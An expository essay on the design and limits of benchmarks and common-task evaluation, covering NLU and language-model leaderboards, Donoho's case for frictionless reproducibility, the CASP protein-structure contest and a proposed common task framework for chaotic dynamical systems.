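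"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" gives an example of an ambiguous label: whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have said yes. The paper cites a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the examples in several inference datasets. On such examples, a trained system can predict the majority's opinion and so outscore a person who gives their own, which can make the system look superhuman even where no answer is clearly right.

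The third criterion gets harder to meet as systems improve. Going from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a system's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many test examples as detecting the larger one. A simple binomial calculation gives about twelve times, because scores near 100% also vary less by chance. Even so, Bowman and Dahl calculate that half a million examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

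Adversarial data collection, in which people write or select examples that a current model gets wrong, is a popular response to saturation and artefacts. It guarantees a hard test, but Bowman and Dahl argue that it can reward systems for being different instead of better. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of questions, and their errors are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%, though they are equally good. WMT25's harder texts carry less of this risk because the organisers did not choose them based on one competitor's mistakes.

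For the fourth criterion, Bowman and Dahl recommend extra metrics alongside the main score. SuperGLUE already had one, a gender parity score. It uses pairs of examples that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and measures how often a system gives the same answer to both. BERT scored 97.8%, but only because it was close to guessing, with an accuracy of 51.7%, so the parity score is meaningless without the accuracy. Extra metrics also have little influence if authors can omit them. SuperGLUE's server required teams to submit answers for the gender pairs, yet most papers that reported SuperGLUE test results left the bias figures out.

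### Costs that leaderboards leave out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, apply the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product, to leaderboards. A leaderboard rewards a gain in accuracy only if it improves a system's rank, whereas a user benefits from any gain, but less so if the system is large, slow or uses a lot of energy. If a simple system scored 81% on a task and a much larger one led with 92%, a small, fast system with 85% might suit many users best but would not top the leaderboard.

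They concede that researchers build efficient systems anyway. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of its language ability. But they think more researchers would do so if leaderboards required teams to report measures such as size and speed, and let users decide how much each one counts. Suppose one system has 92% accuracy and answers in 200 milliseconds, and another has 90% and answers in 20. A user who would give up 2 points of accuracy to save 100 milliseconds would subtract 2 points for every 100 milliseconds each system takes. That gives 88.0 and 89.6, so the user would choose the second.

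Organisers have adopted parts of this proposal. Some challenges have capped memory or other resources, and ARC Prize reports the cost of running a model alongside its score. Such figures help only with qualities that are easy to measure. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also want leaderboards to take account of fairness and of robustness to unusual input. Measuring these requires separate test data, so the question of validity arises again.

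### Tests of general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to claims like Microsoft's that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result was "an important milestone toward general AI". The common task began with practical problems such as speech recognition, where one can check whether the test resembles the job. Nobody can check this for "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because nobody has listed what those abilities include.

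The content of the tests supports this objection. GLUE covers only English, and its organisers collected tasks that researchers found interesting and could easily use, without a theory of what understanding requires. ImageNet's creators wanted to cover the world of objects, but 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues recommend narrower benchmarks for specific tasks. For studying broader abilities, they suggest systematic test suites, error analysis, and experiments that remove one part of a system at a time.

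The best reply is that users want systems that can handle many tasks, and a varied collection of tasks measures this better than a single task does. Church and Hestness point to SPEC, a set of hardware tests that dates from 1988. It measures how much faster a computer runs a range of programs than a reference machine does, and combines the ratios into one number. Buyers can also look up the result for each program. SPEC's average is easier to interpret than GLUE's because SPEC's designers chose programs that buyers run. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a system's ability carries over between its nine tasks, which is useful but much less than general understanding.

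### Benchmarks for language models since 2025

These criticisms apply to many newer tests. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are partly matters of judgement, since two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

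Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest whose questions use numbers small enough to work with by hand. A high score on AIME doesn't show that a model can calculate correctly with larger numbers.

Automatic scoring adds errors of its own. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked 150 runs in which AI agents operated a computer and the scoring program recorded a failure. In enough of these runs to matter, the agent had succeeded. The audit didn't cover recorded successes, so it doesn't show whether the published scores were too low overall. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked cybersecurity benchmarks for known types of fault, such as wrong answer keys and instructions that conflict with the question. It checked 120 combinations of benchmark and fault type, and found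 the fault in 34 of them. A neutral referee who used these scoring programs would apply the same errors to every team, but the errors could still hurt some systems more than others.

### Errors in questions that outsiders cannot read

All these audits needed access to the test material, which outsiders don't have when a test is hidden. Jia and Liang had to use SQuAD's public development set because they could not add sentences to the hidden test paragraphs. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult problems, are public, so *HLE-Verified* (2026) could check them and sort the defects by whether they were in the question, the answer or the worked solution.

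FrontierMath shows that secrecy can let errors in a test go unnoticed. According to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and removed seven more, while removing only five of the 300 easier ones. The corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcement. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which systems write database queries, where correcting the questions and reference answers could change the ranking of the methods.

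Organisers can reduce this drawback without giving up secrecy. WMT publishes its material after each round, so outsiders can check it, but a permanent benchmark would have to replace whatever it released. Publishing only a small random sample would leave fewer problems to replace. If 42% of the problems in a large collection are faulty, the chance that 12 random ones are all sound is about 0.1%. FrontierMath has 12 public problems, but organisers are likely to take special care in checking the problems they publish, so an outside auditor should choose the sample.

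## The argument for common tasks in other fields, premise by premise

DARPA adopted common tasks to protect its money. Advocates now recommend them to other fields mainly because they believe the method speeds up research.

### The case for the method

*Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of the speech researcher, traces the method to IBM, where Jelinek's group compared algorithms on fixed training and test sets with automatic scoring in the decade after 1972. When DARPA made research groups compete in the same way, many researchers complained that they felt back in kindergarten. But ready-made tasks and data allowed new groups to start work, and the groups came to share goals. Most importantly, in Liberman's view, the scores showed gradual progress, which justified decades of funding before there was a product to sell. Many small improvements, without any major breakthrough, made speech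 recognition and machine translation usable in many applications. *Reproducible Research and the Common Task Method*, the Simons Foundation's announcement of a lecture by Liberman, mentions autism research, science education and the teaching of writing as further candidates for the method.

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho attributes the recent progress of AI to three ingredients: shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun exactly, and competitive challenges with a metric and a public leaderboard. Where a field has all three, a researcher can repeat another team's experiment within minutes, change one part, and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and argues that it requires all three.

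| Missing ingredient | What researchers cannot do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Test their methods on a common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Shared code | Build on each other's programs | The $1 million Netflix contest |
| Challenges | Work towards one defined task and score | Exploratory data analysis |

Donoho's challenges are looser than a common task in the strict sense, because they need neither a referee nor hidden answers. Openness can work against a hidden test, as MS MARCO's organisers found when published code made their test less useful sooner. A field can reduce this conflict by sharing its training data immediately and releasing code and test answers after each round.

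The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's article with sixteen discussions, which are listed in Gelman's blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*. Juliana Freire asked in her title whether the model can "scale beyond machine learning", and Peter Rousseeuw called his contribution "An Alternate History for Machine Learning?" Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, welcomed the goal but rejected the idea of a threshold, since every reduction in friction helps a little. He also objected to Donoho's approval of the view that only projects with all three ingredients are "truly empirical science", a standard that almost no research before recent decades would meet.

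Whether a common task would work in a particular field depends on six premises, and a field can satisfy some without the others.

### Premise 1: results in the field cannot now be compared

There is plenty of evidence that self-reported results go wrong outside speech and language research. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists reviews that found leakage, meaning that information about the test data reached the model during training. By May 2024 the list contained 41 papers from 30 fields, which together found errors in 648 studies. In a 2001 review of research on family relations, none of the 15 studies had a separate test set. In a 2012 review in molecular biology, 42 of 59 studies used test data that were not independent of the training data. The list includes only reviews that found problems, so it shows that leakage is widespread but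 not what share of all studies it affects.

Critics can accept all this and still prefer a less demanding remedy. In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) asks only for stronger norms of openness about code, data and models, because readers can then try a program and judge it for themselves. Rerunning a leaky study gives the same inflated number, but a reader with the code has a good chance of finding the leak. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which Donoho co-wrote, proposes a track for refutations and critiques at machine learning conferences. The proposal suggests that leaderboards and shared code have not been enough to correct the record even in machine learning, the field Donoho holds up as an example.

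Open code doesn't show how many runs a team discarded before it published the best one. This matters, Gelman writes, because there is pressure to tune a method to the problem and leave out the details if every student in a laboratory needs several papers a year and each paper has to present a breakthrough. A neutral test is worth the effort where such selection is common, or where teams cannot release their data.

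### Premise 2: success can be scored in a way experts accept

Some fields have an obvious score. Benchopt, one of Donoho's examples, compares optimisation algorithms by running time and solution accuracy, and few specialists would dispute that both matter.

Brain mapping shows how the premise can fail. Tractography estimates the paths of nerve fibres from scans that track how water moves through the brain. Many of its benchmarks reward agreement with invasive tracing and tissue examination. *Human brain mapping at the singularity*, an essay that applies Donoho's argument to this field, objects that those methods also have limits, so neither they nor tractography can serve as the truth. The best method may also depend on the scientific question, in which case naming a winner could discourage researchers from using a method that suits their question better.

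The essay responds that brain researchers could hold common tasks on smaller technical steps, such as removing noise from scans or detecting bad ones, where agreement on a score is easier and many later studies would benefit. Organisers can also simulate data so that they know the right answer. Donoho describes a contest on finding subgroups of patients in clinical trials, in which the organisers drew artificial data from models whose details they kept secret. More than 100 competitors tried to recover the true groups for a first prize of $30,000. But a method can win such a contest because it suits the assumptions of the simulation, so experts have to agree that the simulated patients resemble real ones, which may be no easier than agreeing on a score.

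Questions about cause and effect are especially difficult. A doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same moment, so nobody can write an answer key that states how much the treatment helped each person. Keyon Vafa asks in the title of his discussion whether causal inference is compatible with frictionless reproducibility.

### Premise 3: new test data can be obtained, kept hidden and made representative

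Old data are becoming less suitable for hidden tests, because many entrants will build on models that may already have been trained on them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that evaluators do not know what data such models were trained on. A chemist or historian who organises a common task should therefore assume that any published measurement or document may be in a competitor's training data, even if no benchmark has used it.

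*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that organisers should treat test data as leaked as soon as anyone has shared them online or sent them to a model over a network. Under this very strict rule, each test of a commercial model through its API would use up the questions. The paper recommends time-limited competitions in which independent teams work in parallel. Fields that can easily get new data, such as weather forecasting with its daily observations, could meet this standard, but a field that needs a laboratory experiment for every example could rarely do so.

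Even one good dataset may be hard to get. *Human brain mapping at the singularity* quotes David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, calling the protein structure database behind his work "kind of a unique database in biology". Brain scans need many processing steps before anyone can draw conclusions from them, and organisers who share processed data have already made some of the decisions that competitors might want to improve. The essay also reports a warning from the neuroscientist Brian Wandell, one of Donoho's discussants, that a field absorbed in shared data may neglect making new measurements. The important measurements largely existed in protein research, but brain research may benefit more from better instruments than from better analysis of existing scans.

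Privacy is a smaller obstacle than Donoho's table suggests, because a referee can withhold the patient records from competitors and run each program on them. But teams still need similar data to train on, and organisers often disguise it. A reader of Gelman's blog who had entered Kaggle contests complained that the variables in some of them were labelled only Var1 to Var400. Competitors then cannot use what they know about the subject, so specialists have little advantage.

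Hiding a sample also doesn't make it representative. Donoho lists whether public datasets give a skewed picture of existing data as an open research question, and a hidden test set from the same sources would share any bias.

### Premise 4: someone will pay a trusted referee for years

2i2c, an organisation that provides computing services for researchers, believes that challenges are often missing from open science partly because there are no standard tools for hosting them. It is developing software, frx-challenges, to reduce the custom work. This should help with hosting, the part of the job that takes the least work. Somebody still has to collect new data, check the answer key, deal with complaints and decide whether two accounts belong to the same team.

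Some fields have money to start a challenge. Donoho mentions French research agencies that paid for Benchopt's staff and computing, the drug company Eli Lilly's support for the contest on patient subgroups, and a $6.4 million award from the US Department of Energy for AI benchmarks in high-energy physics. Money to keep a challenge going is harder to find. Even MS MARCO's organisers, who had Microsoft's backing, lacked the resources to produce new test sets regularly.

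A rich sponsor may also have an interest in the result. This is less of a problem when the sponsor wants to use the winning method than when it wants to win. DARPA wanted working speech recognisers and Eli Lilly could use better ways to analyse trials, so an inflated score would have hurt both. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, by contrast, made even an honest result for its own models harder to trust. Research funders, hospitals and industrial buyers are therefore better sponsors than the leading developers.

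### Premise 5: teams gain from taking part

A common task lets a small group prove that its method is good. It can also reward work that journals undervalue. According to *Human brain mapping at the singularity*, reviewers and editors in brain research use "incremental" as a mild insult, whereas a leaderboard credits any measurable improvement. Donoho reports Liberman's observation that even the early contests engrossed competitors, who adjusted their systems, submitted, and immediately tried again.

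Established groups have more to lose. A laboratory that already reports the best results on its own data can at most confirm its position by entering, and it may lose that position. Companies that enter might have to reveal valuable methods. A commenter on Gelman's post called Donoho's optimism naive, arguing that rules protect medical and educational data and that firms keep their code secret whenever they expect to gain more from secrecy than from sharing.

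Funders can change this calculation by making participation a condition of a grant, as DARPA did. Organisers can also let companies compete without revealing their programs, although other teams then learn less. Donoho expects the problem to go away as money and talent move to fields that share, leaving the rest as "backwaters". But this is a prediction about funders, and a group deciding whether to enter next year's contest has little reason to rely on it.

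The researchers who produce the data also need a reason to take part. A leaderboard names the team that analysed the measurements best, and Wandell's warning will come true if the researchers who made those measurements get no comparable recognition.

### Premise 6: a higher score brings the field nearer its real goal

Even Donoho's own account of what a result means leaves this premise open. He writes that researchers in a field with all three ingredients limit themselves to documenting how a specific workflow performs on a specific public dataset, according to a specific metric. He calls this "an extremely limited agenda for research discussion" and values its modesty. But such a record covers only that dataset, so someone has to show separately that the winning method also works on the problem researchers care about. Donoho also accepts that a collection of arbitrary adjustments can win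 a close contest by chance, and he relies on later review by the community to identify the real advances.

Machine learning's record on this point is mixed. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, examined 107 survey papers from many subfields and found that advances often "evaporate under closer scrutiny" or apply less widely than researchers had hoped. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, whose comments Gelman published, found it hard to tell how much of the field's apparent success was overfitting to standard benchmarks. She described a graph from a 2023 talk that showed hardly any improvement over seven or eight years in certified robustness, which is mathematically provable resistance to small changes in the input.

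Liberman can reply with working products, since people now dictate messages and read machine translations. These are strong evidence for tasks that closely resemble the intended use, such as transcribing speech, but much weaker evidence for tasks in a field where researchers want an explanation. A model could predict brain activity very accurately without explaining how the brain works, and *Human brain mapping at the singularity* argues that analysis has to leave room for "the friction of thinking". Liberman answers that tools built for engineering can serve science later. He compares automatic speech and text analysis to the microscope and the telescope, because it lets linguists observe patterns in far larger collections than before. A field can therefore benefit from a prediction contest even if the winning system explains nothing, as long as researchers then use that system in their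 own studies.

### Whether common tasks caused the progress

All six premises could hold and a common task might still not speed up research. Donoho believes that AI could not have advanced as it did within a decade without nearly frictionless reproducibility. But he also estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, and that specialised chips and better ways of organising computation multiplied the available power by another 1,000. Data grew as well. According to the abstract by Cieri and colleagues, the Linguistic Data Consortium was founded in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding language research back. DARPA had already adopted common tasks by then, so common tasks and shared data, the two supposed causes of progress, arrived within a few years of each other.

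Donoho argues that deep learning was not the essential ingredient. Deep learning took over after a system called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, but he cites later work showing that a more mathematically coherent design could have matched AlexNet's gain. He also argues that other methods would have improved if companies had spent billions of dollars on them. This weakens the case for deep learning as the cause, but if almost any method would have succeeded with that much investment, the investment may explain more than the leaderboard does.

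The two explanations overlap, though. Companies invested after AlexNet's win, and Liberman credits common tasks with keeping DARPA's funding stable. A public test may speed up a field largely by showing funders which approach works. If so, an analysis that holds money and computing power constant would remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

Donoho's examples also fit his three-part theory less well than he suggests. Some of his best evidence is that challenges drove large improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and voices long before deep learning. But he also says that some of DARPA's challenges let contestants keep their methods secret, and his table lists the biometric challenges as lacking shared code. Two of his other examples of rapid progress depended on sharing without a contest. Virologists had vaccine candidates soon after colleagues published the genetic sequence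 of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Biologists quickly adopted Seurat, a program for analysing the activity of genes in single cells, because its code and sample data were so easy to use. Donoho thinks this ease mattered almost regardless of other considerations, so Seurat's success shows how fast a method can spread but not whether it was the best one available.

More recent developments suggest that shared code is not necessary. The steep rise in verified ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 came from a commercial model that OpenAI does not share. Donoho had expected the advantage of secretive companies to be temporary, because the cost of training could not keep rising as it had. But OpenAI had years of published research to build on and a public contest to aim at, so its result does not show that openness was unimportant earlier.

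Researchers could separate the causes in several ways, each taking more effort than the last. They could retrain old designs with today's data and computing power, and new designs with the old resources. This would show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from resources, but not whether the contest had produced the better methods. They could also look for fields in which a large public dataset appeared years before anyone organised a challenge, and check whether progress sped up after the dataset or after the challenge. But organisers tend to launch a challenge when a problem already looks ready to be solved, so progress might have sped up then anyway.

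The best evidence would come from a funder that assigned the method at random. It might choose 20 problems, build a hidden test for each, and give every problem the same budget. For ten of them, it would open the test to all teams and publish a leaderboard. For the other ten, it would share the same training data but run the hidden test itself, privately, at the start and after five years. Without these private tests, progress would be visible only in the common-task group. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were about 1.3 times the normal variation in progress between problems, so it could detect a large acceleration but would probably miss a modest one.

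Nobody appears to have run such an experiment. The evidence is mainly Liberman's contrast between research on speakers and research on authors, and Donoho's impression, unsupported by measurements, that fields with only two ingredients progress more slowly. Recht agrees with Donoho that frictionless reproducibility has been the main driver of machine learning, but complains that researchers would rather invent more statistical tests than find out why it works. A field can count on a common task to make results comparable. Faster progress is plausible, but organisers should not promise it to funders.

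### Six questions to put to a field

1. When two teams report different results on the same problem, can an outsider tell which method is better? If not, would publishing the data and code be enough?
2. Would the leading groups agree to a scoring rule before they know who will win under it?
3. Can someone produce new test cases for every round that no team or model has seen, and do they come from the settings where people will use the method?
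4. Who will pay the referee in the fifth year, and does that sponsor have a competitor in the contest?
5. What does a team gain if it expects to finish tenth, and what do the people who made the measurements gain?
6. Has anyone checked that methods with higher scores also do better at the real task, and who will repeat the check as scores rise?

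## Protein structure and physical systems

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins adopted a common task in 1994, and most of the six premises hold in their field. Applied mathematicians proposed a common task in 2025 for dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules. The two cases differ most in where the hidden answers come from. Laboratories keep finding previously unknown protein structures, while the first tests for dynamical systems use equations that anyone can solve on a laptop.

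### How CASP gets unpublished answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a shape in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so researchers try to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested their methods every two years since John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure:

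1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have not yet released to the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of structures.
2. The organisers publish the amino acid sequences of suitable proteins, called targets.
3. Teams submit predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors score the predictions blindly against the laboratory structures and rank the teams.

Under the rules for CASP's seventeenth round (CASP, 2026), assessors can't compete in the part they judge. Teams must describe their methods in an abstract to be eligible for recognition from the assessors or a talk at the conference. They see no scores before the deadline, so they can't adapt to the test. The modelling season was due to end on 31 August, and laboratories had until 1 September to hand over their data.

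The test depends on laboratories keeping their results out of papers, preprints and conference material until the predictions have been submitted. In return, CASP invites them to co-author papers in a special journal issue. The laboratories give up little, because they planned to publish the structures anyway. CASP obtained 1,300 targets this way in its first sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 groups in 15 countries suggested 103 structures for the 2024 round.

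### The GDT score

CASP's best-known metric is the Global Distance Test total score, GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far apart the matching α-carbons are (each amino acid has one, in its backbone). UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* defines the score as the percentage of α-carbons within a threshold distance. In full, it averages four thresholds:

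GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and the prediction places 120 of them within 1 ångström, 160 within 2, 180 within 4 and 190 within 8. The percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 95, and the score is 81.25. A loose end that points the wrong way costs only a few points, whereas an average of all the distances could make the whole model look bad.

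The score can still be misleading if a protein has two rigid halves joined by a flexible link. A model with both halves perfect but the wrong angle between them would score only about 50, because the program can align only one half at a time. The organisers therefore split some proteins into separate evaluation units. In this example, each half would then score 100.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

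DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018 and won with its AlphaFold system. By DeepMind's count, AlphaFold modelled 24 of the 43 hardest protein segments to high accuracy, compared with 14 for the next best method. According to CASP, 2018 was the first year in which the folds (overall shapes) of most proteins were computed correctly.

According to DeepMind, the redesigned AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 across all targets in 2020 and 87.0 on the hardest ones. The Decoder reports that it predicted the structures of 70 of nearly 100 sequences as accurately as laboratory methods could. In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Moult described the result as "so close to the experimental limit, that it was just astonishing".

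### What CASP contributed

AlphaFold had learned from structures in the PDB, so a high score on published proteins could have been partly memorisation. The blind test largely ruled this out, so biologists could believe the result without trusting the company. Fidelis told NIGMS, the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, that CASP's impact was "bringing rigor into the field".

It is harder to show that CASP made the breakthrough happen sooner. AlphaFold needed the PDB, which biologists would have filled without a contest. Blind tests have not been enough to produce a similar breakthrough for RNA, a molecule related to DNA. CASP has tested predictions of RNA structure since 2022, and a separate series called RNA-Puzzles had already run similar challenges. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure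 Biology* that almost all RNA predictions in 2024 were poor if no related structure was known, and that deep learning did no better than older methods. The researchers think the main reason is probably a shortage of training data, since the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, but RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

The RNA tests were still useful because they contradicted claims that deep learning had solved the problem. CASP also helps methods spread. In 2022, Björn Wallner's group did best on antibody complexes by running AlphaFold many times with varied settings and selecting from the results. By 2024, another group had expanded this method and given all entrants about 8,000 models for each of many targets. The extra models helped some weaker teams but generally didn't improve the best results.

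Predictions have also exposed mistakes in the experimental structures that serve as the answer key. In 2024, an assessor compared computed and experimental structures with the raw microscope data and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental ones. FrontierMath's errors lasted longer partly because few people could check its answers, whereas CASP's assessors examine its answers in every round and the laboratories then publish them.

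### The rounds of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 round drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions. Progress had slowed since AlphaFold 2, for different reasons in different categories.

| What teams predicted | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Almost no change since 2022, probably because predictions are near the limit of experimental accuracy |
| Protein complexes | Average contact score of about 0.8 out of 1 for the best model of each target |
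| Complexes with antibodies or similar molecules | Poor scores on three of eight targets, even for the most impressive group |
| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | Median error just over 1 ångström for AlphaFold 3, but an average of nearly 2 |
| How strongly such molecules bind | Rank correlation of 0.42, where 1 is perfect |

Kryshtafovych and colleagues usually use the closest model that any group submitted for each target. A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick that model, so their figures are somewhat better than any one method would achieve. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. The top groups' lead also shrank when the assessors counted only each group's first-choice model instead of its best one.

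The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 on the drug-like molecules as a control, and it comfortably beat every participating group. Without that control, the winner of the category would have looked like the best method available. The test was relatively easy, because the PDB already contained similar complexes for many of the molecules.

For 2026, CASP concentrated on problems that deep learning had not solved. Its rule of thumb for laboratories was that a protein AlphaFold 3 models well is probably too easy, but "If it struggles, we want it." Choosing proteins this way avoids saturation, but it puts AlphaFold 3 at a disadvantage against its rivals, as Bowman and Dahl warned about adversarial test data. Average scores from 2026 will also be hard to compare with earlier ones.

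The first reported results come from a winning team. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the conference in Rome, including those for single proteins, complexes in general and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models. The report, which relies on information from the supercomputer centre, gives ranks but no scores, so it doesn't show whether predictions of immune complexes have become accurate enough to be useful.

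CASP is well regarded, but its funding is uncertain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists an award of $638,990 for 2024 and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. CASP's website still named NIGMS, which is part of NIH, as its sponsor in 2026, but it is unclear whether the grant was renewed. At the 2024 rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or roughly $10 per submission. That excludes the much larger cost of determining the structures, which the laboratories' own funders pay.

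### A common task framework for dynamical systems

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) propose the same approach for machine learning in physics and engineering. They object that existing benchmarks let researchers test their own methods on data they can see. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into software and tested it on two systems.

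The Lorenz system has three variables that change according to

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − xz − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

with σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes a quantity u that varies along a line, which the researchers represent by 1,024 points:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + μ ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0

Both systems are chaotic, so forecasts from slightly different starting states diverge until they have nothing in common. Each dataset has four groups of tasks.

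| Task | Data the team receives | What it must produce | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 10,000 exact time steps | The next 1,000 steps | 2 |
| Noise | 10,000 steps with medium noise and 10,000 with high noise | The same steps without noise, and the next 1,000 | 4 |
| Scarce data | 100 steps, exact and noisy | The next 1,000 steps | 4 |
| New parameters | Three long series with different parameter values, and 100 steps with a new value | The next 1,000 steps with the new value, which lies between the old ones or outside their range | 2 |

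For short forecasts and noise removal, the score is

E = 100 × (1 − ‖truth − prediction‖ / ‖truth‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. If the true values are 3 and 4 and the prediction is 3 and 3, the error is 1, the size of the truth is 5, and the score is 80. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction of all zeros scores 0. Scores can be negative, down to a minimum of −100.

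This formula would be unfair for long forecasts, because chaos makes exact prediction impossible. The long-term score instead compares statistics, much as a climate forecast gives the usual range of temperatures rather than the weather on a particular day. For the Lorenz system, it compares how often each variable falls within each range of values. For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, it compares the strength of waves of different lengths. The twelve scores are also averaged, but Kutz and colleagues want readers to look at all twelve when choosing a method for their own problem.

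They named Sage Bionetworks, an organisation that runs biomedical challenges, as the referee. Sage alone would hold the test data, and every team would have to share code that reproduces its result. Wyder and colleagues later planned a Kaggle competition, with no launch date. Until then, they invited researchers to install the software and evaluate methods themselves, so results would still be self-reported.

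### One thousand random starts

Kutz and colleagues demonstrate the danger of self-reporting with a small experiment. They trained a neural network to fit the curve

f(x) = A cos(Bx) + Cx + D

from noisy points with x between 20 and 40, then tested it on x from 0 to 50. Three fifths of the test range therefore lay outside the training range, and the network had to extrapolate. They repeated the training 1,000 times and changed only the random numbers from which the network started.

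All the runs fitted the training data about equally well, but their typical error on the test range (the root mean square) varied from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A team that published only its best run would report an error less than half the average, although its method was the same as in the other 999 runs. Even with 20 runs, a team would have an 88% chance of getting at least one from the best tenth.

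A hidden test set prevents this if teams can submit only once. A team can tell almost nothing from the training data about which run will extrapolate well, so it has to submit one without knowing whether it is a lucky one. At GLUE's limit of two submissions a day, a team would need 500 days to try all 1,000 runs. A researcher can also solve the problem without an independent evaluator by publishing the average and spread of many runs, but readers then have to trust that no runs are missing.

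The experiment uses a toy problem designed to be hard, so it doesn't show how much published results exaggerate. On that question, both papers cite a 2024 review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, which found weak comparisons and reporting bias in machine learning for fluid equations.

### Results for the two equations

Wyder and colleagues gave each method up to eight hours of automatic tuning per task on the same type of computer, then retrained it five times and averaged the scores. The table shows four of the methods and two trivial guesses. An LSTM is a neural network with a memory. DeepONet is a network designed to learn how one function depends on another. Reservoir computing feeds data through a large random network and trains only its output layer. SINDy searches for a short equation that fits the data. The last three columns break down the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) average.

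| Method | Lorenz average | KS average | KS, forecasting and noise | KS, scarce data | KS, new parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 64.5 | 15.6 | 32.1 | 22.3 | −47.2 |
| DeepONet | 57.8 | 7.0 | 15.0 | −2.5 | 2.1 |
| Reservoir computing | 54.9 | 18.9 | 63.2 | −56.2 | 36.2 |
| SINDy | 19.2 | −3.0 | −20.4 | 16.4 | 10.3 |
| Always the average | −4.7 | −3.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −20.9 |
| Always zero | −39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

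On KS, only five of the twelve methods had a better average than a forecast of all zeros. Reservoir computing ranked first overall and scored a nearly perfect 99.97 on the short forecast, but it failed badly with only 100 steps of data. A single overall score would not show that an engineer with few measurements should prefer the lower-ranked LSTM.

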